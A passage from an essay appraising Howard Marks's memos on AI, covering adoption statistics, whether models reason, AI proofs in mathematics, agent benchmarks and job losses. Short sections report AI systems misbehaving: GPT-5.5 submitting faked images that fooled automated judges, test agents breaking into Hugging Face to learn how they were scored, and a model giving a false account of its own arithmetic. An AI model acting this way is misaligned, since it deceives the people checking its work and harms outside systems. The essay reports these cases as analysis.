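Claude was also describing a market in which its maker, Anthropic, competes. Anthropic sells access to Claude and to its coding product, Claude Code, and gains when investors and companies believe that AI can replace expensive labour. Marks nevertheless introduced Claude's opinion in the postscript on jobs with the words "Perhaps most authoritatively".

In the next passage, Claude estimated that if Claude Code handled 30% to 50% of structured, pattern-based software work, $150 billion to $250 billion of labour value a year would move to AI computing. Claude called the 30% to 50% "conservative". Both ends of the dollar range imply that this kind of work costs $500 billion a year in total, but the extract gives no source for that figure. In December, Marks had reported that Claude Code's revenue was running at about $1 billion a year.

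The value of the labour is also a poor guide to what Anthropic or anyone else would earn. If an AI does $100 of work and competition pushes its price down to $5, the seller collects $5 and the customer keeps the rest. In December Marks had asked a related question, whether price wars would pass AI's savings on to customers, but he didn't apply it to Claude's estimate.

None of this shows that Anthropic trained Claude to exaggerate, and Claude did set out the sceptics' case. But Marks told his clients who makes Claude without pointing out the company's commercial interest. If an Anthropic sales manager had written the same passage, Marks would surely have mentioned the manager's employer as a reason for caution. People do discount an AI's arguments when they suspect a slant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT had less success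 talking people out of economic misconceptions if they saw it as politically biased.

### The adoption figures

Marks also consulted other chatbots. He asked ChatGPT about a famous remark attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson, that the world needed only five computers, and accepted its warning that the story was apocryphal. He used Perplexity for the history of AI. At the end of the passage that draws on Perplexity's answers, Marks wrote that "400 million or so individuals and 75-80% of companies" already use AI. He named no source for either figure, so it is unclear whether they came from Perplexity.

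Marks's figures for AI use don't fit well with others, including his own. In his December 2025 memo, he had listed "One billion users already" among the arguments of people who think AI isn't a bubble. Eleven weeks later, in a passage about the astonishing speed of AI's spread, he gave less than half that number and didn't comment on the difference. The Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported in December that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. That is a third of the share Marks gave ten months earlier, though the share should have risen since then.

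All of these figures could be correct, because "user" and "company" can mean different things. A count of users may include everyone who has ever tried a chatbot, or only those who used one this month, this week or today. It may cover one product or all of them. It may include only people who pay, or it may count accounts, and one person can have several. Monthly and daily counts for the same product can easily differ by a factor of two or more.

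Estimates of how many companies use AI depend on how a survey treats company size. Suppose an economy has 90 small companies with 5 employees each and 10 large ones with 500 each, and that 20% of the small companies and 80% of the large ones use AI. A survey that counts every company equally will find that 26% use AI, while a survey of only large companies will find 80%. A survey that counts employees will find that 75% work for a company that uses AI. All three figures are correct, so a headline writer could truthfully report that AI use is at 26% or at 80%.

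The definition of AI matters just as much. Perplexity's history, as Marks retold it, begins with spam filters and recommendation engines. By that standard, almost every company with an email account uses AI. A stricter survey might count only companies that used AI in their work during the past two weeks. Surveys also differ in which countries they cover and whether they count a company as a user when only one employee uses AI. Marks's 75–80% most likely reflects larger companies or a loose definition of use. The Census figure is the better guide to the typical American business, since most businesses are small.

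Marks used the figures to support his claim that "Nothing has ever taken hold at the pace AI has." He compared AI with the computer, which took nearly 40 years to get from the ENIAC of 1945 to IBM's personal computers. But he counted from the first machine for the computer, and for AI from less than two years before his memo, when, according to Perplexity, business and the media began to treat generative AI as a general-purpose technology. If he had counted from the spam filters Perplexity mentioned, AI would have taken more than 15 years. If he had counted from when personal computers went on general sale, most of the computer's 40 years would disappear. Generative AI has still spread very quickly, and a billion users would support his claim better than the 400 million he chose. But neither number can establish that AI spread faster than anything before it, because the comparison depends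 heavily on the starting dates.

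## Whether an AI model thinks or only rearranges what it has read

Fortune took its headline about Marks from a passage of the tutorial in which Claude answered the charge that it can't really think. Claude summarised the sceptics' case as saying that a language model only recombines patterns from human writing, which limits what it can do and makes it "a very talented cover band, not a composer". Marks printed both the charge and Claude's reply, then wondered whether he was belabouring "a distinction without a difference". The distinction may not matter for routine work, but it does in unfamiliar cases, even in something as simple as addition.

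### Retrieval, pattern matching and reasoning

Suppose someone asks a computer for 36 + 59. Retrieval means finding a stored answer, so the program looks up the line "36 + 59 = 95" and copies it. Pattern matching means answering from regularities in past examples. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, and two numbers about this size add up to something in the nineties, so the answer is probably 95. Reasoning means working through steps that follow from one another, so the program adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

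All three methods give 95, but they differ on 48,317 + 26,925. Probably nobody has written this sum down, so retrieval finds nothing. The patterns suggest a number near 75,000 that ends in 2, which leaves many candidates. Carrying gives 75,242, and it works for numbers of any length.

In practice, a program that combines enough patterns in the right order is hard to tell apart from one that reasons. Even carrying in arithmetic is a pattern that children learn at school. It is more useful to ask how far a method keeps working beyond the examples it came from.

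### How predicting words can produce abilities

A model's internal numbers start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces a penalty. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gave that word a 1% chance, the penalty is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7.

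The blog post *What is an LLM?* illustrates this with a network of 11 artificial neurons and 18 connections, which handles only the letters A, B and N and learns to spell "banana". Given "banan", it should predict "a". Memorising is good enough here because the network has only one word to learn.

A model can't learn to add by memorising sums, because there are about 8 billion ways to pair one five-digit number with another and the training text contains very few of them. An adjustment that stores a single sum reduces the penalty only when that sum comes up again, while an adjustment towards a rule about final digits reduces it for every sum. Over trillions of adjustments, rules that cover many cases therefore tend to build up. Prose favours such rules too. If a sentence gives a company's revenue as $50 million and its costs as $45 million, a model that can subtract will better predict the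 profit that follows. It can learn to do this without anyone programming subtraction and without that sentence appearing in the training text.

A model may not learn a good rule. Models also memorise passages that appear often in the training text, such as famous poems, and they can learn shortcuts that work on that text but fail elsewhere.

Marks is right that a model, like a baby, develops its abilities through exposure, but he is wrong to write that "An AI model is the same". A baby drops a spoon, sees what happens and drops it again, whereas a model at this stage of training only predicts text that people have already written. The model also needs far more material. Developers train large models on trillions of words, while a child starting school has heard perhaps tens of millions. The child also goes on learning for life, while a model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once training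 ends. If a user corrects the model, the correction stays in its context window and is gone in the next conversation, unless the software saves a note and shows it to the model again.

Marks also wrote that training consists of "teaching the model how to think", which suggests that the people training it know exactly what they are teaching. Claude's phrase in the November memo, that these systems are "grown rather than designed", is better.

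### What researchers have found inside models

Nobody wrote the rules a model follows, so interpretability researchers study the activity inside the network to see whether it reasons. David Bau, who works on this, told Persuasion that most of the questions are about what information the network holds and what it uses that information for. A model can hold a fact that has no effect on its answer, so finding the fact inside it doesn't show that the model used it.

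In the November memo, Marks quoted Claude on a finding that passes this test. When a model composes rhyming verse, it settles on the word that will end a line before starting that line. Anthropic published the work in 2025. Its researchers gave an earlier Claude model a first line that ended in "grab it". They found activity representing the word "rabbit" inside the model before it had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". To find out whether the model was using this information, they suppressed the activity, and the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green" and didn't rhyme.

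This finding rules out the crudest version of the sceptics' view, in which a model picks each word without planning ahead. Marks's description of AI as predicting the next item in a series is accurate about the output, but a model can produce one word at a time while working towards a much later word. The finding doesn't rule out recombination, since "rabbit" and "habit" had surely appeared many times in the model's training data.

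The same researchers studied how the model added 36 and 59. One group of pathways estimated the answer, and another worked out the final digit. The model combined these results, using the patterns described above, to get the exact answer, 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

A model can give a right answer and still give a wrong account of how it reached it. In the tutorial, Claude told Marks, "I learned reasoning patterns from training." This may well be true, but Claude's saying so is weak evidence for it.

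### Graham, Buffett and Munger

Claude's reply to the sceptics was about Marks himself. It told him that Benjamin Graham, the founder of value investing, had taught him about the margin of safety, which means paying so far below intrinsic value that a mistake in the estimate does little harm. Buffett had taught him about quality, and Buffett's partner Charlie Munger about borrowing ideas from many disciplines. The argument has four steps:

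1. Everything Marks knows about investing came from other people.
2. He combined it into something new.
3. A model also learns from other people and combines what it has learned.
4. So the fact that a model's inputs came from other people can't show that it doesn't think.

Step 1 is false as it stands. Claude wrote that every input was "someone else's thinking". Marks replied, "Of course, this is completely true", but in the next sentence he said he had also learned from "actual experience". He had joined a bank that held the Nifty Fifty and seen what happened to people who paid 80 times earnings, which taught him something he could not have learned from Graham. The argument can still work if step 1 is limited to "much of what Marks knows", but a critic could then reply that the rest made the difference.

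Step 2 is a compliment to Marks, so he was poorly placed to dispute it. But the argument doesn't depend much on whether Marks himself produced something new, because it needs only one person who did so from other people's ideas. Darwin is an example, since he took part of his theory of natural selection from Malthus's essay on population.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3, because "combines" is too broad. It also describes a program that shuffles sentences from Graham and Buffett at random. Claude seems to have seen the problem, because it ended by asking whether a system can combine its inputs in ways that are "genuinely novel and useful". That is the right question, but answering it requires evidence about what models produce, rather than a comparison of their education with Marks's.

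The conclusion follows, and it refutes one bad argument against AI, but it doesn't show that a model thinks. A library also consists of other people's ideas, and it doesn't think. The sceptics in Claude's summary had also said that a model has no experiences and no real understanding of the world, and the extract Marks printed doesn't address either point. He still came away asking whether AI's way of learning is "really different from ours".

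Lichtenberg argued in Fortune that Marks had read Graham and had also applied the margin of safety in real markets, lost money, felt fear and revised his ideas. Claude has never been through that process, Lichtenberg wrote, and "cannot simulate" it.

This is a good objection to the kind of training described so far, but Lichtenberg's "never" is too strong, because developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the results, and the training procedure makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model writes code that fails its tests, it becomes less likely to write code like that. This is a loop of action, consequence and revision that a model can repeat far more often than any person could.

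His objection still has force where outcomes are slow or hard to score. A program can test code in seconds, but a loan may take seven years to go bad, and one bad loan doesn't prove the decision was wrong. An investor whose calls are right 55% of the time would need nearly 400 independent calls to show convincingly that he was beating chance. Few people make that many large calls in a career, so Marks's own feedback was limited too. But he could still revise his ideas after 50 years, whereas a model in use doesn't learn from its mistakes until its developers train it again. A model also learns whatever raises its score, which can be a trick for passing the test.

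Nothing about reinforcement learning suggests that a model feels fear. But it is unclear how much this hurts its judgement, since fear also makes people sell when prices are lowest.

### Does it matter, if the work gets done?

Claude also argued to Marks that even if the sceptics are right and a model only matches patterns, "the economic implications are identical". If the model can produce the analysis of a research associate who earns $200,000 a year, the person paying for it won't care whether it is "really" thinking. The economic question is "does AI do the work?" Marks found this argument convincing.

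Marks was mostly right to accept Claude's argument. Employers have never needed a theory of the mind to hire an accountant, and an AI can displace workers whether or not it understands anything. Claude's argument identifies the mistake in claiming that AI can't threaten jobs because it doesn't truly think.

But Claude added that the work must be "reliable enough to be useful", and an employer can't always judge this from finished work. For example, one program might look up sums in a table covering all the numbers below 100, while another adds digit by digit, carrying as needed. If an employer tests both on two-digit numbers, they get identical scores. The employer learns which one to trust only when five-digit numbers need adding, and by then may be relying on the program that uses the table.

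Credit analysis has the same problem. One analyst approves loans because companies of a certain kind have always managed to refinance their debts. Another works out whether each company could pay its interest at a higher rate. While interest rates stay low, they may approve the same loans and have equally good records. If rates jump, the first analyst's method fails on many loans at once. An employer who had asked both analysts how they reached their decisions would have had some warning. But a model's answer to that question may not describe what it did, as the addition experiment showed.

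Rare failures can also outweigh ordinary savings. Suppose a model saves $2,000 on each report, but one report in 200 involves something unusual that the model gets wrong, which costs the employer $1 million. The mistakes cost an average of $5,000 per report, so the employer loses an average of $3,000 per report, even though the model saves money on 199 out of 200. If the mistakes cost less or a human check reliably caught them, the model would be worth using. So the implications are "identical" only if pattern matching and reasoning fail equally often and equally badly in unusual cases, which is part of what the sceptics dispute.

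### Breaking new ground

Marks asked whether AI could "have a new idea", or see an apple fall and develop the notion of gravity. In February Claude called a similar question "real and unresolved". Mathematics offers a fairly clear test, because an open problem is one that nobody is known to have solved, and a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Much of the checking uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step.

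On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an unreleased model that had solved or made substantial progress on 372 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all came from a single agent and a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium product. A few of the problems may have forgotten solutions in old papers, but retrieval can hardly explain hundreds of results.

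Another result from that month is even harder to explain as repetition, because it contradicted what most of the field had assumed, which was also the prevailing opinion in the model's training text. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2 to the power n attempts, which for 100 variables is about a million trillion trillion. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method must take time that grows exponentially with n, and researchers had built a great deal of work on it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model discovered the method, and the proof has a Lean version.

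In November, language models apparently proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it through prime numbers. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to one million. There are actually 78,498. The hypothesis is that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, and the square root of one million is 1,000. The title is a joke about "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for the view that language models string words together without understanding them.

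Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent proof checkers accepted it.

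Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wanted to combine two different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof derives from an argument that the mathematician Stepanov used for a related problem, in which a quantity called multiplicity is central. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed the chain's length, a suggestion that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

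So the sceptics in Claude's summary were right that an AI model recombines what it has read, but wrong that this keeps it from producing anything new. The proof is new, even though it recombines what people had already worked out. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment to Quanta Magazine that the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human discoveries often build on earlier work in the same way, as Newton's did on Kepler's and Galileo's results.

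Gary Marcus, one of the doubters from February, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to how people were interpreting it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. This is a fair warning against giving Claude all the credit for the proof, but anyone who uses it to argue about what AI can do in general has to account for OpenAI's October results, almost all of which came from a single prompt. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques, which is hard to reconcile with what Alpöge wrote about the theta lifts.

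It is too early to say how deep the new ideas are, because people can't yet follow the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its written length is about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge's figure of more than 250,000, which Marcus repeated, was a joke. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract and explain the ideas, though Alpöge thinks others will shorten the argument quickly.

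Marks had also asked whether AI could "think of things we haven't told it to think of". The nearest case is a smaller result from August. Jarred Sumner had set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it found a new theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Nobody had asked for that theorem, and Anthropic calls it an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude (2026) is the named author of the paper, which states that the argument and its verification are the author's. Still, a person chose the subject and guided the investigation, so this isn't quite the daydreaming by a river that Marks had in mind.

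### Fields without a proof checker

Marks and Claude raised slightly different questions in February. Marks asked whether AI could solve problems that nobody had solved before, and the answer is now yes. Claude was doubtful about situations "with no pattern in the training data to draw on". The Riemann hypothesis is a poor test of that, because mathematicians had written about it for more than 150 years. A financial crisis with a new cause, or a company selling something that has never existed, would be closer to what Claude described.

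Mathematics also has an unusual advantage because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is over 99%, and a reliable checker lets the user pick out the correct proof. A user without a checker would have to guess among the 500 answers, with about a 1% chance of being right, or a little better if some look wrong. A checker also helps in training because it supplies the scores for reinforcement learning.

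There is some evidence from mathematics that AI models make mistakes experts miss at first. Aaronson noted that, by 20 November, several AI results without a Lean certificate had been wrong enough to retract, but nobody had needed to retract one that had a certificate. Models presumably make such mistakes in fields with looser standards of proof too.

This is why Marcus argues that the success may not spread. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing, and business and biology have nothing like it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, drew a far more alarming lesson from the proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Both men think the methods are limited to roughly what people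 can test, but they disagree about how much that includes.

Quite a lot of work can probably be checked. Programmers can run code, engineers can simulate a design, and physicists can often check a calculation against known cases. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a very heavy calculation from his old field, because he found it hard to judge how difficult a new mathematical idea had been. Von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that Claude had done it a month later. Parts of office work can be checked too. A lawyer can confirm that a cited case exists, and an accountant can confirm that the totals agree, though neither check shows that the advice was wise.

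Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and led to little outside chess. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model, an earlier version of which had taught Marks about AI. At least some of its skill at long, careful argument probably carries over to other work, but nobody can infer how much from the proof itself. Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better", and the only way to find out whether a model has become better at negotiating is to look at the contracts. Investing skill is harder to judge by results, because forecasts can take a long time to prove right or wrong and luck plays a large part.

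## AI as a tool and AI as a worker

The tutorial divided AI into three levels. Marks's fears about jobs depend heavily on its claim that AI had reached the highest level by early 2026. At Level 1, chat, the user asks questions and the model answers them. At Level 2, tool use, the user tells the model to find information, analyse it and do something with the result. At Level 3, autonomous agents, the user sets a goal and describes the finished product, such as its length and the points it should cover. The agent then does the work, checks it and delivers it.

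Claude told Marks that AI had moved from chat in 2023 to tool use in 2024, and was now at Level 3, agents. It described agents as "labor replacement at the task level" and said the step from tool use to agents separates a $50 billion market from one worth trillions.

### One credit report at three levels

Suppose a packaging company wants to borrow $50 million for seven years, and an analyst at the lender has to report on whether the company can repay.

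With chat, the analyst types in that the company makes an operating profit of $20 million a year and already pays $5 million in interest. The model calculates that profit covers interest four times, and that the new loan, at 8%, would add $4 million of interest and reduce the cover to about 2.2 times. The analyst still has to find the accounts, think of the next question and write the report.

With tool use, the analyst tells the model to download five years of accounts, calculate the cover for each year and put the results in a table. Then the analyst tells it to repeat the calculation with profits halved, which lowers the cover to 1.1. This saves hours of work, but the analyst has to think of every step.

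With an agent, the analyst asks for a ten-page report by the next morning on whether the company can repay. The agent has to decide for itself to test whether the company could still repay if profits fell. If a footnote in the accounts shows that the company has guaranteed a subsidiary's debts, the agent has to notice this and look into the subsidiary.

Chat and tool use are easy to tell apart because the model either can or can't act outside the conversation. The line between tool use and agents is much less clear. An analyst who writes out 20 steps in advance can go home while the model carries them out. Another analyst who gives the same software only a goal, but answers its questions every ten minutes, may get something close to tool use. The level therefore depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do.

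Claude also told Marks that Level 3 was "Not assistance – replacement", which confuses autonomy with reliability. An agent can write the whole credit report alone but miss the guarantee, and then the lender still needs the analyst. Payroll software has no autonomy, since it follows fixed rules, but it still replaced a great many clerks. The effect on jobs depends on how often the finished work is good enough, which the three levels don't measure.

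The tutorial was probably Level 1 on Claude's own scale, since it consisted of written answers to prompts. Marks experienced first-hand how good chat had become, but he turned to a blog post for evidence about agents.

### Shumer's essay and its critics

Shumer (2026) wrote *Something Big Is Happening* for friends and relatives outside the technology industry. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had noticed that Covid was coming. Marks reprinted three long extracts and mentioned that the essay had received over 50 million views in less than a month.

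One extract is about Shumer's own job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it finished. The agent had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed the flaws it found. Shumer wrote that the result was "usually perfect" and that GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released days before, seemed to have something like judgement and taste.

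Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed with Matt Shumer's essay that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but called its tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that the evidence was almost entirely personal. He also rejected the comparison with Covid, because a virus spreads whatever institutions do, whereas AI has to get past regulation, purchasing departments, liability rules and inertia.

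Pavón is right on both points, though Shumer's personal account still has some value as evidence. Any programmer with $20 could try the same thing that afternoon, so Shumer would have had trouble making it up. But he chose the apps and judged the results himself, so his essay is a poor guide to how often agents succeed.

Shumer's claims about other people's jobs are much weaker. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), the version he adapted for Fortune, he wrote that in the medium term "nothing that can be done on a computer is safe". He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to go through what programmers just had. But most of their work is much harder to test than a program.

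Shumer's full essay cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for the claim that the length of task AI can complete by itself doubles every four to seven months. METR measures length by how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At the claimed rates, that length would multiply by between about 3.3 and 8 in a year. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

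This is very fast progress, but a lender would soon dismiss an analyst who got half the credit reports wrong. Applying METR's measure outside software is also risky, as a test on freelance work shows.

### How often agents finish paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test closer to Claude's idea of replacement. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the design in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video, data analysis and web development. Each project comes with the client's brief and files. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth over $144,000, or about $600 each. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the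 agent's version.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released three weeks before the February memo, later raised the record to 4.17%, or ten projects. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. US export controls interrupted that test after 218 projects, but the score would have been 14.6% even if the model had failed the remaining 22. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

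Some of the improvement came from the software around the models rather than the models themselves. In July, the testers added a second agent that checked the work as a fussy client would and sent it back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for other models. An employer can do the same, so these gains are real.

According to 新智元, METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI holds in fields such as programming but not on the Remote Labor Index. A forecast based on task length may therefore be of little use for predicting which office jobs AI can do.

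The rise in the score from 16% to 41% over four months could be enough to make agents worth using. Suppose a client pays $150 for an agent's attempt, spends $60 worth of time checking it, and hires a freelancer for $600 if the work is no good. At a success rate of 16.1%, the average cost is $713, so the client would do better to hire the freelancer straight away. At 41.3%, the average cost falls to $562. The client breaks even at 35%, so on these assumptions trying an agent first now saves a little money, even though agents still fail on most projects.

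The client can't yet leave the checking to another AI. When the Center for AI Safety tried automated judges, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover that they were faked only by opening the model and looking at its geometry.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because somebody has already written the brief and gathered the files. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two in the title, met the group's standard for an employee. The economist Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has a higher opinion of AI. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he defends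 his remark that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 staff economists.

Furman admits that he chose a provocative example, and Hong's result deserves more weight because Epoch AI ran the tasks. But Furman and Hong can both be right. An experienced economist who knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer may get more from a fast but unreliable assistant than from 20 slower people. That makes AI a very good tool for Furman, but 20 people would still lose their jobs.

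Claude's claim that AI had reached Level 3 was therefore true of programming in February 2026, because people were giving agents goals and getting finished software back. It was far too early as a claim about replacing labour in general, since the best agent at that time could do about one freelance project in 24. Shumer had also predicted in his Fortune article that if AI "even kind of works" at something, it would do it near perfectly in six months. That didn't happen, but by November AI had improved much more than people who dismissed him in February would have expected.

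### Could an agent refuse instructions?

Marks also wondered whether AI might develop its own motives and refuse to obey, like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on the astronaut who wants to switch it off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

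So an agent can get out of control without motives like HAL's, by pursuing its assigned goal in a way nobody allowed. This risk comes with Level 3, because the user sets only a goal and the agent chooses the steps. For example, an agent checking whether the packaging company pays its bills on time might try to log in to a supplier's accounts.

### What replacing a worker is worth

Claude told Marks that a tool that makes an analyst 20% faster is worth perhaps 20% of the analyst's salary, while one that does a whole category of the analyst's tasks is worth all the pay for those tasks.

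If an analyst earns $200,000 and a tool makes her 20% faster, her employer gets another $40,000 worth of work, provided it has a use for it. If the employer only needs the same amount of work as before, she finishes it in 1/1.2, or 83%, of the time, which saves about $33,000. Claude's 20% is a fair approximation.

Suppose she spends 40% of her time on routine credit reports and an agent takes over all of them. By Claude's rule, the agent is worth $80,000. But she now does her whole job in 60% of the time, which is the same as making her 67% faster. In this calculation, a tool that helps and an agent that replaces differ only in how much time they save. An employer with one analyst still needs her for the rest of the work, so the agent is worth whatever she produces in the time it frees. An employer with five analysts like her could let two go.

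Claude thought the difference was greater than that, comparing chat and tool use to faster horses and agents to the automobile. The automobile replaced horses but also created millions of jobs for drivers, so the comparison is less gloomy than it sounds. Marks now fears that driving jobs will be among those lost to AI.

Claude's estimate for software has $150 billion to $250 billion of labour value a year moving to AI, out of a base of $500 billion. That base would pay five million programmers $100,000 each. The United States has fewer than half that many software developers, so the figure must cover other countries or other kinds of work.

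The estimate doesn't account for falling prices or the cost of checking the work. If a programmer needs 15 minutes to review code that would have taken an hour to write, a quarter of the saving disappears and the range falls to roughly $112 billion to $188 billion.

Claude also assumed that the world wants a fixed amount of software. Suppose AI halves both the programming time an app takes and its price. If customers then buy one and a half times as many apps, programmers lose a quarter of their hours. If they buy three times as many, programmers work 50% more. Marks wrote that he couldn't imagine software companies needing as many people to instruct Claude as they had needed to write code. He may be right, but that depends on how much more software people would buy at lower prices, which neither he nor Claude estimated.

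### Marks's worry about jobs and purpose

Marks put his thoughts on employment in postscripts to both memos because he considered them separate from the question of a bubble. In December, he expected AI to replace large numbers of entry-level workers, including junior lawyers who search for precedents and junior analysts who build spreadsheets. He asked where experienced professionals would come from if nobody started as a junior. His list of jobs that machines can't do began with plumbers, electricians and masseurs.

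He supposed that governments would respond with a universal basic income, sending cheques to millions of people without work. He doubted that they could afford it while income tax receipts were falling, and he worried even more that the cheques wouldn't replace the reason to get up, the structure for the day and the self-respect that a job gives people. He pointed to the opioid addiction and shorter lives that had accompanied the loss of mining and manufacturing jobs. But the communities that lost those jobs also lost income, so their history can't show how much harm a lack of purpose does by itself. Many retired people like living without a job, but most have already had a career.

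Marks also questioned the optimists' claim that AI will make the economy grow much faster. He used the identity that GDP equals the hours people work times their output per hour. If AI raises output per hour, he reasoned, it will take fewer hours to produce the goods we need.

The identity is correct, but it doesn't predict unemployment. Suppose people work 100 hours and produce $50 of goods an hour, for a total of $5,000. If AI raises output to $62.50 an hour, they can produce the same $5,000 in 80 hours, or work 100 hours and produce $6,250. In the past, countries have mostly chosen more goods, along with somewhat shorter working hours.

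Marks anticipated this and asked who could afford the extra goods if many people had lost their jobs. All the money from a sale becomes somebody's income, as wages, profits or rent. There would therefore be enough income to buy the goods, so his question is about who would get it. It might go mainly to the people who own the AI, who might save more of it and would buy different things.

How fast the change comes matters more than whether AI is a tool or a worker. Marks quoted an estimate by Joe Davis, chief economist of the fund manager Vanguard, that AI could save 43% of working time in about four out of five jobs. If all jobs have equal hours and the remaining fifth don't change, AI would save about 34% of all working time, and output per hour would rise by about 52%. Over 20 years, that is growth of 2.1% a year, an ordinary rate for the United States. Over five years, it would be 8.8%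 a year, and employers would have far less time to find other work for people.

In February, Marks said that speed made the problem much worse, since AI can put people out of work faster than they can train for new careers. He now cited the head of advertising copy at an e-commerce company, who had told him that AI could replace 80% of her staff, and Waymo's driverless cars, which were already handling about a fifth of taxi trips in San Francisco.

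He also reported the optimists' reply, which he had heard mostly from people in technology. Farm machinery, factories and the internet all led to predictions of mass unemployment, and each time new jobs appeared. Marks conceded that it "isn't unreasonable" to expect the same again, and that nobody can prove something won't happen. But he said he wasn't enough of a futurist to imagine the new jobs, or enough of an optimist to trust that they would come.

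Marks's failure to imagine new jobs is weak evidence that they won't appear, because a farmer in 1826 couldn't have imagined a software tester. Shumer made a stronger argument, that displaced factory workers could move into offices because machines couldn't do office work, whereas AI improves at whatever people retrain for. If he is right, AI will also do the new kinds of work that appear. History can't settle this, because every earlier machine left much work that only people could do.

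Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the change will be slower. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argues that no milestone companies reach in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. The experience of freelancers supports him so far, because clients still have a lot of checking to do even after a large jump in test scores, but the agents that could prove him wrong are only months old.

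Marks offered one hopeful thought, also from Davis, that AI might only make up for the roughly 16 million American baby boomers who will retire by 2035. They are nearly a tenth of the country's labour force, so their retirement could prevent many layoffs, but it would not help graduates whose entry-level jobs no longer exist.

### What has happened to employment
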